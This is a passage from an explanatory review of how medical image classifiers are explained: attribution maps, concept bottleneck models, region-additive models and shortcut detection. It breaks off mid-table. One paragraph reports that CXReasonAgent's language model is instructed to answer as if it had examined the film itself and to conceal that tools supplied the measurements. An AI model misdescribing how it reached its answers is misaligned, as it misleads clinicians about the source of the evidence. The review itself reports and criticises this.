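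The researchers prove that only one method meets the usual requirements and also keeps a group's value the same however the rest of the input is divided. It adds up the individual Shapley values of the group's members, which is impractical for images because it requires a value for every pixel. The single-removal score is also unaffected by how the rest is divided, and it takes less computation. Hiding the heart lowers the logit from 1.8 to 0.6 regardless of how the rest of the film is divided. However, this score counts interactions more than once, as the earlier example showed.

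### Cutting a heatmap to fit the anatomy

An explanation can also look anatomical without giving scores to anatomical units. Zhang, Zhu and Luo (2025), in *SegX*, start with an ordinary Grad-CAM or SHAP map and keep only the part inside a clinically relevant region:

1. A classifier makes a prediction, and an attribution method produces a map.
2. Software selects the 5% of pixels with the highest scores.
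3. A separate segmentation network outlines the region that matters for the disease, such as the skin lesion.
4. Software deletes the selected pixels that lie outside the outline.

They tested this on skin lesions and chest radiographs with two classifiers and two attribution methods. Overlap with the expert's region (shared area divided by combined area) rose in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.012. For example, it rose from 0.176 to 0.188 for Grad-CAM on skin images.

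We can learn little about the classifier from this rise. Suppose the heart covers 100,000 pixels of the invented film, and the map selects 20,000 pixels on the heart and 30,000 around a text marker in the corner. The overlap is 20,000 / 130,000 = 0.15. After SegX deletes the pixels around the marker, it is 20,000 / 100,000 = 0.20. If the segmentation is accurate, deleting pixels outside the heart never changes the shared area or enlarges the combined area, so the overlap can't fall. Even a map of random noise would score higher after SegX, because some of its pixels would lie outside the heart and be deleted.

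The cut map is more plausible, but it hides the marker, which accounted for most of the selected pixels. The same could happen with a real classifier. *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024) found that a network trained to detect enlarged hearts used pacemakers as well as the heart, and used objects at the edge of the image when the heart was hidden. SegX with a heart mask would delete any highlighted pixels at the edge.

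Zhang and colleagues recognise the danger. They criticise earlier methods for hiding the background, because clinicians could then overestimate the model's reliability. To guard against the same effect in SegX, they add a certainty score, SegU, which is the overlap between the uncut map and the clinical region:

*c* = |map ∩ region| / |map ∪ region|

On the invented film, a SegU of 0.15 would appear next to the cut map. A clinician can read a low value as a warning that much of the original map lay outside the heart. But the value also depends on the size of the region. The map always selects 5% of the pixels, so even a map lying entirely on the heart could not score above 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5, and the limit would be lower for a small lesion.

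### Does a plausible map mean a correct prediction?

SegU assumes that correct predictions tend to come from clinically relevant regions. Zhang and colleagues compared its average value for correct and incorrect predictions:

| Images | Classifier | Method | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.015 |
| Skin | DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| Chest | DenseNet | Grad-CAM | 0.086 | 0.025 |
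| Skin | ResNet | SHAP | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Skin | DenseNet | SHAP | 0.124 | 0.123 |
| Chest | DenseNet | SHAP | 0.072 | 0.055 |

The averages are higher for correct predictions in every row, but the difference is large only for Grad-CAM. The researchers attribute SHAP's weak result on skin images to the way it spreads scores across the picture. The results for ResNet on chest films are hard to use because the two versions of the score contradict each other in a way that suggests swapped figures. Averages also cannot show how often SegU would catch an individual wrong prediction. The classifiers may also have done better on large lesions, which allow more overlap, in which case SegU partly measured lesion size.

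*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested a similar assumption more thoroughly, with two networks, three hospitals and three explanation methods. The anatomical plausibility of a map did not show whether the prediction was correct, and it added at most negligible information to the network's own confidence. Plausibility was clearly informative in only one setting, DenseNet-121 on one set of Vietnamese films, but there its relationship to correctness was the reverse of that at the training hospital, so a warning system calibrated before deployment would have made errors harder to detect.

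The researchers' explanation for this is that a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest just as it does for a true positive. If the network wrongly classifies the heart in the invented film as enlarged, its map will probably still lie on the heart. This study used the whole chest region, while SegU uses the disease region, so SegU could still detect some errors that the broader check missed.

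### Training a network to produce better maps

Developers can also change the maps during training by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + *λ* × explanation loss

In explanation regularisation, the explanation loss might penalise scores outside an expert's outline, and *λ* sets how much that loss counts. The hope is that a network whose maps lie in the right place will also rely on the right evidence.

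Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested one form of explanation regularization using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. Their explanation loss penalised the model when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan differed from the original map flipped or cropped in the same way. Training did not use the tumour outlines.

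| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Maps whose highest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the scores inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion test (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion test (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Scores improved on the insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance, but got worse on the deletion test and did not change on the third. The differences in faithfulness were about as large as the variation between subsets of patients, and the researchers trained with only one random seed. The evidence therefore shows no consistent gain in faithfulness, but it does not rule one out.

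Maps concentrated on the tumour may have been the wrong goal for this dataset. Earlier work found that software can predict the tumour type from parts of these images outside the tumour, because of how the slices were chosen. For pituitary tumours, both networks classified more than 94% of the slices correctly, yet less than 6% of the map's scores lay in the tumour. If the network uses the surroundings, a map concentrated on the tumour would be less faithful to it.

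In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) removed this uncertainty by adding the misleading evidence themselves. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of clothing. The square imitates the markers found in some medical images. After training, they tested the networks on pictures in which the shortcut was random, so relying on it no longer helped.

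They compared training that constrains the map with training that changes the pictures:

| Kind of training | Largest average gain in accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forcing the map onto the clothing | 1.6 points |
| Also training on pictures with the background removed | 4.8 points |

Forcing the map onto the clothing raised the clothing's share of the scores by up to 14 percentage points on average, but changed the networks' behaviour much less. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it directly. Removing the background worked better because it also removed the square. It worked less well against a colour tint across the whole picture, because the tint remained on the clothing.

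In one test with the corner square, the researchers combined all the training methods. The network relied less on the square and its maps moved to the clothing, but the maps became less faithful. The researchers attribute this to the maps changing more than the network did, so that the network still used some evidence its maps no longer showed. The test used small artificial pictures, and the researchers say that tests on medical images are still needed.

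### What overlap with an expert's outline can show

*Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024) counts an explanation as reliable if it closely matches the area of disease that experts marked. This criterion measures plausibility. A map that correctly showed the classifier relying on a chest drain would fail it, even though the map would reveal a serious fault.

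*SAIL* (2026) builds information about the retina's layers into a classifier of retinal scans, then applies standard Grad-CAM. It measures the share of the map's scores that falls in each layer and treats this as evidence of "anatomical faithfulness". Because the method changes the classifier as well as the map, the classifier may really rely on the layers. But the shares show only where the map's scores fall, and a removal test would be needed to show what the classifier uses.

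Low overlap is just as ambiguous. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared Grad-CAM and a variant, HiResCAM, with expert outlines of retinal damage from diabetes. The overlap was low, with an average Dice score of about 0.13, although the best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.92 on images from another source.

The usual explanations for a low Dice score are a wrong map or a classifier that relies on other evidence, but these maps may also have been too coarse. One of the networks divides the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. If a map marks exactly the right patch around a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels, the Dice score is 2 × 100 / (100 + 1,024) = 0.18, even though the map found the lesion.

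Overlap between the map and the expert's outline is informative when the researcher independently knows one of the other facts. If the prediction collapses when the area inside the outline is hidden, the network relies on that area, and a map that misses it is wrong. In the invented case, hiding the heart lowers the logit by 1.2, so a heatmap that ignored the heart would omit evidence the network uses. Jin and colleagues had this kind of knowledge about their synthetic tumours. If the map has instead passed faithfulness tests on that network, its overlap with the outline shows how far the network relies on the disease.

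## What if the model is built from clinical features?

Most of the explanations so far were produced after a network had made its prediction, so researchers had to test whether they matched the network. Developers can avoid that test by computing the prediction from anatomical units or clinical measurements. If software labels a film "enlarged heart" whenever the cardiothoracic ratio exceeds 0.50, the invented film gets that label because its ratio is 0.51. However, an inaccurate heart mask then changes the prediction as well as the explanation.

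Developers have used three main designs, each of which keeps some step hidden:

| Design | Reason it would give for the invented film | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Segment, measure, apply a rule | "The ratio is 0.51, above 0.50" | Why the segmentation network drew the heart's border where it did |
| Predict clinical concepts, then decide from them | "The film shows an enlarged heart" | How the network recognised the concept |
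| Add up one contribution per region | "Heart +1.1, lungs +0.6, everything else +0.3, constant −0.2" | How each region's image became a number |

### Measure first, then apply a rule

*Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (Gupte, Niljikar and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that outlines the heart and chest with a U-Net, divides the heart's width by the chest's width, and classifies the heart as enlarged if the ratio is above 0.5.

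The model was trained on 1,952 films on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the heart and chest. On test films from the same sources, the best version correctly identified 96% of the enlarged hearts and 81% of the normal ones. On 183 films from another hospital, it correctly identified 97% of the normal hearts and either 84% or 87% of the enlarged ones (the paper gives both figures). The average error in the ratio was about 0.02, twice the margin by which the invented film exceeds the threshold.

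These figures show how well the software reproduces a radiologist's measurement, not how well it finds heart disease, because the "correct" answer was a ratio above 0.5 calculated from the radiologists' boxes. Gupte and colleagues also used 0.5 for films taken in either direction. Chamveha and colleagues used the same cut-off but note that ratios from 0.50 to 0.55 count as mild enlargement.

Lee and colleagues' CXReasonAgent applies the same rule in conversation. Its language model answers only after a tool has measured the film and applied the criterion. Like *CARE-X*, it raises the threshold to 0.55 for films taken from front to back, so the hypothetical heart counts as enlarged only because its film is PA (taken from back to front).

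Lee and colleagues tested the agent on 1,946 simulated dialogues. With Gemini 3 Flash as its language model, 99.7% of the answers agreed with the measured evidence, compared with 43.1% when Gemini 3 Flash worked directly from the film. The comparison favours the agent because the reference measurements came from the same tools that it uses. On 100 of the dialogues, a fixed template with no language model reached 100% once it had the right tool output. The 99.7% therefore shows that the language model accurately reports the tool's measurements. If the tool is wrong, the answer will be wrong too, and the researchers have not established whether the agent can detect such errors.

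Under one of the agent's instructions, the language model must answer as though it had looked at the film and made the measurements itself, without mentioning that anything else supplied them. An answer such as "I count 9 right posterior ribs" can therefore be correct about the ribs but misdescribe how the system got the count.

The rules cover only findings that somebody has turned into a measurement. Lee and colleagues asked the agent 50 questions outside its scope, including whether a film showed pneumonia, and it declined them all.

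### Two rules for an irregular heartbeat

In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting, so the ECG has no P waves and the gaps between beats are irregular. In *WaSP-ECG*, Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2022) used these two signs to detect the condition in images of ECGs. They first trained a U-Net to label the waves, using 32,000 simulated ECGs and masks from the same simulator. Software then located each QRS complex in the mask, calculated how much the gaps between beats varied, and checked for a P wave about 250 milliseconds before each complex. If too few complexes had a P wave and the gaps varied too much, it reported atrial fibrillation.

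The two signs come from cardiology, but Brisk and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the pair that worked best on a validation set.

The detector found only 53% of the cases, and 52% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 score (a combined measure of the two) of 0.52. The best network trained to classify the images directly reached 0.85. Brisk and colleagues also converted the masks back into ECG signals and gave those to a classifying network, which scored 0.77. The masks had evidently kept much of the evidence, and the rule, which used only two numbers, discarded a good deal of it. They did not test the rule on raw ECG signals, for which many rule-based detectors already exist.

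### A tissue map between scan and diagnosis

An earlier system also segmented the image first, but used a second network instead of a rule to make the decision. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces three-dimensional scans of the retina. The first network labelled each point of a scan with one of 15 classes, including normal tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts. The second network received only this map and recommended urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation alone. It was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans.

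On 997 new patients, the system chose the wrong referral for 5.5%. The two best retina specialists made errors in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they had only the scan. A single network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had a 5.5% error rate, so the intermediate map did not measurably reduce accuracy. The map also made the system easier to adapt to a scanner from another manufacturer. The researchers had to retrain only the first network, and referral accuracy stayed about the same.

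A doctor can inspect the map and know that the referral was based only on what it shows. But the doctor can't tell from the map which tissue made the case urgent, because the second network, which reads the map, is as hard to follow as any other. Removal tests would be simpler on the map than on a scan, because a researcher could relabel a pocket of fluid as normal retina and rerun the second network without having to draw realistic healthy tissue.

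### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. One model predicts from the image *x* whether each item on a list of clinical concepts is present, and another predicts the label from those concepts alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

A clinician who disagrees with a concept can correct it and let *f* recalculate the label. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) uses this structure for lung nodules, and its malignancy score depends only on six concept probabilities.

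Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, built a concept model called XpertXAI from 35,893 chest radiographs and their reports:

1. A radiologist spent about 20 minutes listing the phrases that point to each of six labels, and grouped them into 17 concepts such as "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart".
2. Software searched each report for the phrases, skipped negated mentions, and recorded which concepts were present.
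3. A convolutional network, InceptionV3, learned to predict the concepts from the film.
4. A decision tree learned to predict the label from the concepts in the reports.

For a new film, the network's concept scores go into the tree, and the explanation lists the two concepts with the highest scores.

A radiologist with more than ten years' experience scored XpertXAI's explanations alongside LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps for an ordinary InceptionV3 classifier. The scores covered 60 films, 40 with cancer and 20 healthy, and ranged from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The maps mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy film and on most of the cancers, and the radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

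The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the comparison was uneven. The word "unremarkable" fully explains a healthy film, whereas it is unclear what a heatmap of one should highlight. On a film with cancer, the word "mass" can earn full marks even if the network responded to the wrong spot, while a heatmap has to highlight the right place. The heatmaps also explained a different and weaker classifier, and may have accurately shown that it relied on poor evidence. Only one person scored the explanations, apparently the radiologist who had supplied the concepts.

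The explanations are also less tied to the prediction than the design suggests, because they list the two concepts the network is most confident about, and the decision tree may have ignored both. For an enlarged heart, the list contains only one concept, "enlarged heart". XpertXAI would explain the invented film by repeating its label, whereas the ratio at least gives the clinician something to measure.

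### Reasoning from disease to finding

The same group addressed the first of these weaknesses a year later. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, replaced the decision tree with a model of how diseases produce findings, called XpertCausal. A radiologist marked each pairing of 11 concepts and six labels as strong, weak or absent. The probability of a finding is then

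P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − *λ*) × Π(1 − *η*)

Here *λ* is the chance that the finding appears without any of the diseases, and the product runs over the diseases present, each with its own strength *η*. Training adjusts the strengths but cannot create a link that the radiologist marked as absent.

In the radiologist's table, an enlarged heart is linked only to heart failure. Suppose that *η* is 0.7 for this pair, *λ* is 0.05, and 10% of patients have heart failure. An enlarged heart then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% of patients with heart failure and in 5% of the others. Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

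P(heart failure | enlarged heart) = (0.1 × 0.715) / (0.1 × 0.715 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.61

The finding raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.61. It contributes the natural logarithm of 0.715 / 0.05, or 2.66, to the explanation, so the explanation now ranks concepts by their effect on the diagnosis.

XpertCausal reached an AUC of 0.797, XpertXAI 0.736 and the ordinary InceptionV3 0.683. A version that learned all its links from the data reached 0.763, but one of those links implied that heart failure makes a film look "unremarkable". A radiologist can spot such an error by reading the table of links, which is an advantage over an ordinary network. No radiologist has yet rated XpertCausal's explanations.

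### One contribution per region

*RegionFM* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) describes a brain MRI classifier whose logit is a sum of regional scores. The classifier uses an unchanged foundation model, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of scans.

1. Segmentation software labels the brain's structures, and the researchers combine the labels into 15 clinical groups, such as the frontal lobes, the ventricles and the cerebellum.
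2. For each group, software makes a copy of the scan in which the rest of the brain has the group's mean intensity.
3. The foundation model turns each copy into an embedding, a long list of numbers.
4. Software standardises each number by subtracting its average among the training participants and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. Each group has its own weights, which turn its standardised embedding *z*ₖ into one score, *s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *z*ₖ.

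The logit is the sum of the scores and a constant:

logit = *b* + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₅

This removes several earlier difficulties. Suppose an additive model gave the invented film the scores in the first table of this section. Dropping the heart's score lowers the logit by 1.1 whichever other regions are present, so the single-removal score and the Shapley value are both 1.1. Because of the standardisation, the model treats a region that scores zero as average for the training data. This includes any region that the segmentation software failed to find, since those also score zero.

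Zhang and Tang trained RegionFM to detect cognitive impairment in 226 people from a collection called OASIS-1, and Alzheimer's dementia in 1,104 people from another called NACC. These are the average AUCs over five random divisions of the data, with Neuro-JEPA as the foundation model:

| Model | OASIS-1 | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, foundation model retrained for the task | 0.760 | 0.938 |
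| Whole brain, foundation model unchanged | 0.683 | 0.925 |
| RegionFM with clinical groups | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| RegionFM with individual atlas regions | 0.556 | 0.659 |

The OASIS-1 results are largely inconclusive because the grouped model's AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across data splits. On NACC, RegionFM is clearly worse than the retrained whole-brain model. Given one random person with dementia and one random healthy person, RegionFM ranks them in the wrong order 15% of the time, compared with 6% for the whole-brain model. Zhang and Tang's claim that RegionFM "can approach" that model's performance is generous for NACC. Most of the loss comes from splitting the brain up rather than from leaving the foundation model unchanged, since the unchanged model reached an AUC of 0.925 on whole brains.

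With Neuro-JEPA, individual atlas regions did much worse than groups of regions, probably because a tiny structure in a uniform grey brain gives the foundation model little information, and because about 100 sets of weights are hard to learn from so few people. The advantage of grouping depends on the foundation model. With BrainIAC, groups scored higher than single regions on NACC (0.746 against 0.675) but slightly lower on OASIS-1 (0.616 against 0.626).

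To see which groups mattered, Zhang and Tang subtracted each group's average score among healthy people from its average among patients. The lateral temporal, parietal and frontal groups were among the top five in both collections, which fits earlier studies of brain shrinkage. The medial temporal groups, which would normally include the hippocampus, were not in the top five in either collection, although the disease affects the hippocampus early. RegionFM scores the left and right medial temporal areas separately, which may explain why neither ranked higher.

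The sum is exact, but each term comes from a network whose workings nobody can follow. A score of +0.8 for the lateral temporal group does not show whether the cause was shrinkage, brightness or something else. The score may not even reflect that group alone, because every copy of the scan keeps the outline of the whole brain. The cerebellum's score, for example, could partly reflect the brain's overall shape.

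An additive model could in principle follow a clinical rule, even one based on a ratio, because taking logarithms turns division into subtraction. For the invented film, the heart would contribute ln 14.0 = 2.64, the chest −ln 27.5 = −3.31, and the constant −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The total is 0.02, just above zero, so the heart counts as enlarged. But a clinician shown "heart +2.64, chest −3.31" would hardly recognise the cardiothoracic ratio.

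### Does the model lose accuracy?

*Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of self-explaining models, lists a trade-off between performance and explainability as a limitation of concept-based methods. The atrial fibrillation rule and RegionFM on NACC both lose performance. The retinal system does not, and the concept models outperform the ordinary network.

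The loss seems to depend on how much evidence the intermediate step discards. De Fauw and colleagues' map keeps the three-dimensional position of 15 kinds of tissue, and a deep network interprets the map. The rule for atrial fibrillation keeps only two numbers. Two widths are enough to detect an enlarged heart because they define the finding. Gupte and colleagues cite a comparison by Sogancioglu and colleagues in which segmentation models detected enlarged hearts better than classifiers and needed fewer training images.

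The concept models' win is less convincing. The ordinary InceptionV3 had a low AUC of 0.683, and a stronger classifier might have closed the gap. In the 2026 comparison, the researchers also used phrase lists to extract both the concepts and the disease labels from the same reports. "Infection" and "pneumonia" may therefore be nearly the same label, which would help a model that learns the concept as a step toward predicting the disease.

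### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a model predicts heart failure from the single concept "enlarged heart". During training, the first network learns to output 0.86 for enlarged hearts with congested lungs and 0.81 for enlarged hearts with clear lungs. The second model can then predict heart failure whenever the score is above 0.84, and the explanation would cite the enlarged heart even though lung congestion determined the prediction.

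Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task in terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

The predicted concept *Ĉ* leaks if it carries more information about the label *Y* than the true concept *C* does. Leakage also undermines corrections, because when a clinician changes one concept, any information about it in the other concepts' scores stays the same.

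*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. Shuffling makes the concepts meaningless, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. A popular design that generates its concepts without human labels still leaked strongly in these tests, which used everyday photographs. Another check replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model that makes predictions from the concepts was relying on something other than their meaning.

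High accuracy is no evidence that the concepts match their names. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random concepts can preserve a network's accuracy if there are enough of them, and the number needed grows with the size of the network's internal representation. Lists of 11 or 17 clinical concepts are probably too short for random concepts to do this, but their scores can still leak information beyond the named concepts.

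A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true concepts do. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a design that predicts the label from the image and bypasses the concepts, so the concepts did not have to carry extra information about the label and did not explain the prediction.

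The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the second model, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. In the example, 0.86 and 0.81 would both become "yes". Training the two models separately also helps. XpertXAI's decision tree learned from the yes-or-no concepts in the reports rather than from the network's scores, so it could not learn to use extra information hidden in those scores. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that training both models together caused significant leakage even when researchers had made the concepts statistically independent. Some designs add a direct route from the image to the label so that the extra information can bypass the concepts, but the concepts then explain only part of the prediction.

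### Who labels the features?

A concept model needs to know which concepts are present in thousands of training images, and a segmentation model needs outlines. Paying radiologists to supply either is expensive. Several of these projects found cheaper sources:

- **Reports:** Rafferty and colleagues needed 20 minutes of a radiologist's time because the hospital's reports already described the films. The software can record only what the reports mention, however, so a finding that the radiologist left out becomes a "no".
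- **Partial outlines:** De Fauw and colleagues had people outline about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, roughly the work of outlining 21 scans completely.
- **Simulation:** Brisk and colleagues' simulator produced the wave masks along with the ECGs.
- **Existing software:** RegionFM relies on standard brain segmentation programs and needs only a diagnosis for each person.

Developers can also ask a large language model to propose the concepts and an image-text model to score them on each image. Hou and colleagues warn that such concepts may be invented, clinically inappropriate or only weakly connected to the image. A network can instead discover its own visual concepts without concept labels, but the results are often hard to put into words. Dermatology has progressed further than most specialties because it has well-defined diagnostic criteria and public collections of images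 with concept labels.

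## Which explanations reveal that a model uses the wrong evidence?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut has a fault that affects every patient, even if most of its answers are right. The pneumothorax models that rely on chest drains, for example, do well on patients who already have one. A classifier can also correctly rely on the heart and lungs and still be wrong about one patient. Finding a shortcut therefore requires examining the model over many images, while catching a wrong prediction requires a warning about a single image. An explanation may be good at one of these tasks and useless for the other.

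### A unit for everything else

An explanation that scores only named organs misses text markers and scanner artefacts at the edge of the film. Adding the "everything else" unit from the earlier Shapley example fixes this. In that example, the unit accounts for 0.4 of the logit of 1.8, or 22%.

The 0.4 drop in the logit shows that the unit matters, but not which part of it is responsible. Some of the unit's influence may be legitimate, since a network that compares the heart with the chest needs to see the chest wall. A researcher can divide the unit and cover each part separately. If covering the corner that contains the marker lowers the logit by 0.35 and covering the rest lowers it by 0.05, the network is relying mainly on the marker.

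A score near zero does not show that the model ignores the wrong evidence, because a marker that adds 0.5 and a spine that subtracts 0.5 would cancel out. The explanation must also include a unit for that evidence, which the whole-organ scores in the CT study by Brioso and colleagues did not.

The region outside the anatomy can also be used during training. *Learning To Focus* (2026) describes a method that averages a network's attention inside and outside an anatomical mask and corrects the network only when attention to the background dominates. Comparing averages makes the method less sensitive to small errors in the mask's border.

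### Text markers in COVID-19 radiographs

The best-known shortcuts of this kind come from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Like the earlier groups, they took the positive films from one source and the negative films from another. The positives came from a public collection of 408 images, gathered largely from scientific publications, and the negatives came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

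The network did well on new films from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spain. Heatmaps made with expected gradients, a version of SHAP, suggested why, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the film, or the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the heatmaps suggested by editing films. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film, the negative film's logit rose by 13.85, enough to take a probability from 0.001 to 0.999, and the positive film's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's logit as much, and only four raised the negative film's logit more. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to its top corners, where they tend to lie in the positive films,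 raised the logit by 6.57. These edits show that the network could use the markers and the shoulders, but they involved too few films to show how often it did.

Testing at another hospital would not have found every fault. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back, at new hospitals as well as the original one. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, using it as a shortcut can raise the score on the external test too.

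### Cropping the film to the lungs

An obvious remedy is to delete everything outside the lungs before training. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained three networks on whole radiographs and again on segmented lungs, to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from healthy lungs. The F1 score for COVID-19 fell in all three:

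| Network | Whole film | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The heatmaps also changed. Teixeira and colleagues combined the LIME and Grad-CAM maps of all test images, which avoids picking convenient examples. The maps often concentrated on the upper corners of whole films, where hospitals print annotations, but mostly followed the shape of the lungs on segmented films. They conclude that the less accurate networks are more reliable.

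The change in the heatmaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because a segmented film has nothing outside the lungs to highlight. In a more informative test, the researchers trained networks to identify which collection a film came from. The best average F1 score over the two main collections was 0.93 for whole films and 0.78 for lungs alone. Most COVID-19 films came from one collection and most healthy ones from the other, so some of the 0.78 may reflect disease. But the lungs probably still contained enough information about the source for a classifier to use.

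Several kinds of shortcut survive cropping:

- **Devices:** chest drains, tubes and wires cross the lungs. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, gradient maps highlighted monitor wires and breathing tubes as well as the lower lungs.
- **Image processing:** a scanner's noise, contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those in the lungs.
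- **Outline:** the shape and size of the lungs on the film vary with the patient's position, and the cropped image keeps both.

Cropping also removes real evidence, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how much the model relied on the shortcut. According to *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks*, standard masks miss about 23% of the right lung and 33% of the left compared with CT. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), masks with a narrow margin lowered the average F1 score of both networks tested, and a wider margin recovered part of the loss. When the diagnosis is an enlarged heart, a lung mask would remove the heart.

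Sourget et al. trained DenseNet-121 networks on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, with a box around both lungs blacked out. The AUC was still at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident who looked at films without lungs found 2 of the 35 conditions present. Networks trained on whole films also did better on films without lungs than on lungs alone, so they had learned to use information outside the lungs. Establishing this did not require a heatmap, but the test does not identify which evidence the networks used.

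Eye photographs from Sourget et al. show a shortcut that neither cropping nor a region score would catch. Doctors judge glaucoma from the cup-to-disc ratio, and the size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease. Sourget et al. trained a network on cut-out optic discs and then slightly enlarged the cut-outs of the glaucoma patients only. The AUC rose to 1.0, so the network treated a larger disc as evidence of glaucoma. The cut-out's outline makes size unusually easy to detect, and a network that sees the whole eye may depend on size less. A heatmap or region score that pointed to the disc would look reassuring whether the network used the disc's size or the ratio. Only an edit that changes the disc's size and keeps the ratio could distinguish the two.

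### Comparing rankings across models

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, for instance, although clinicians generally cannot say which features give it away. A heatmap of such a shortcut would not look suspicious. OSCAR, which *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduced in December 2025, looks for these by comparing three networks:

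1. The test model is the classifier under suspicion.
2. The baseline model learns the same diagnosis from data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, is balanced.
3. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute itself.

Software makes a heatmap from each network for every test image, divides the image into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. The median rank over all images gives one ranking per network. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute model more than the baseline model can explain. The partial correlation measures this:

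*ρ* = (*r*ₜₐ − *r*ₜᵦ *r*ₐᵦ) / √[(1 − *r*ₜᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)]

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, and *t*, *a* and *β* stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. If the test ranking correlates at 0.8 with the attribute ranking and 0.5 with the baseline ranking, and the attribute and baseline rankings correlate at 0.4, then *ρ* is (0.8 − 0.2) / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.76. If the test and attribute rankings correlated at only 0.2, *ρ* would be 0, because the baseline would account for all of their correlation.

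The researchers built the shortcuts into the training data. For chest radiographs, 4,975 of the 5,000 films with pleural effusion came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it came from men. They divided images into regular grids, superpixels that follow average edges, or, for brain MRI, the 95 named regions of an atlas.

| Images and task | Network | Grids | Superpixels | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
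| Faces, blond hair | ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.96–0.97 | – |
| Faces, blond hair | InceptionV3 | 0.85 | 0.85–0.86 | – |
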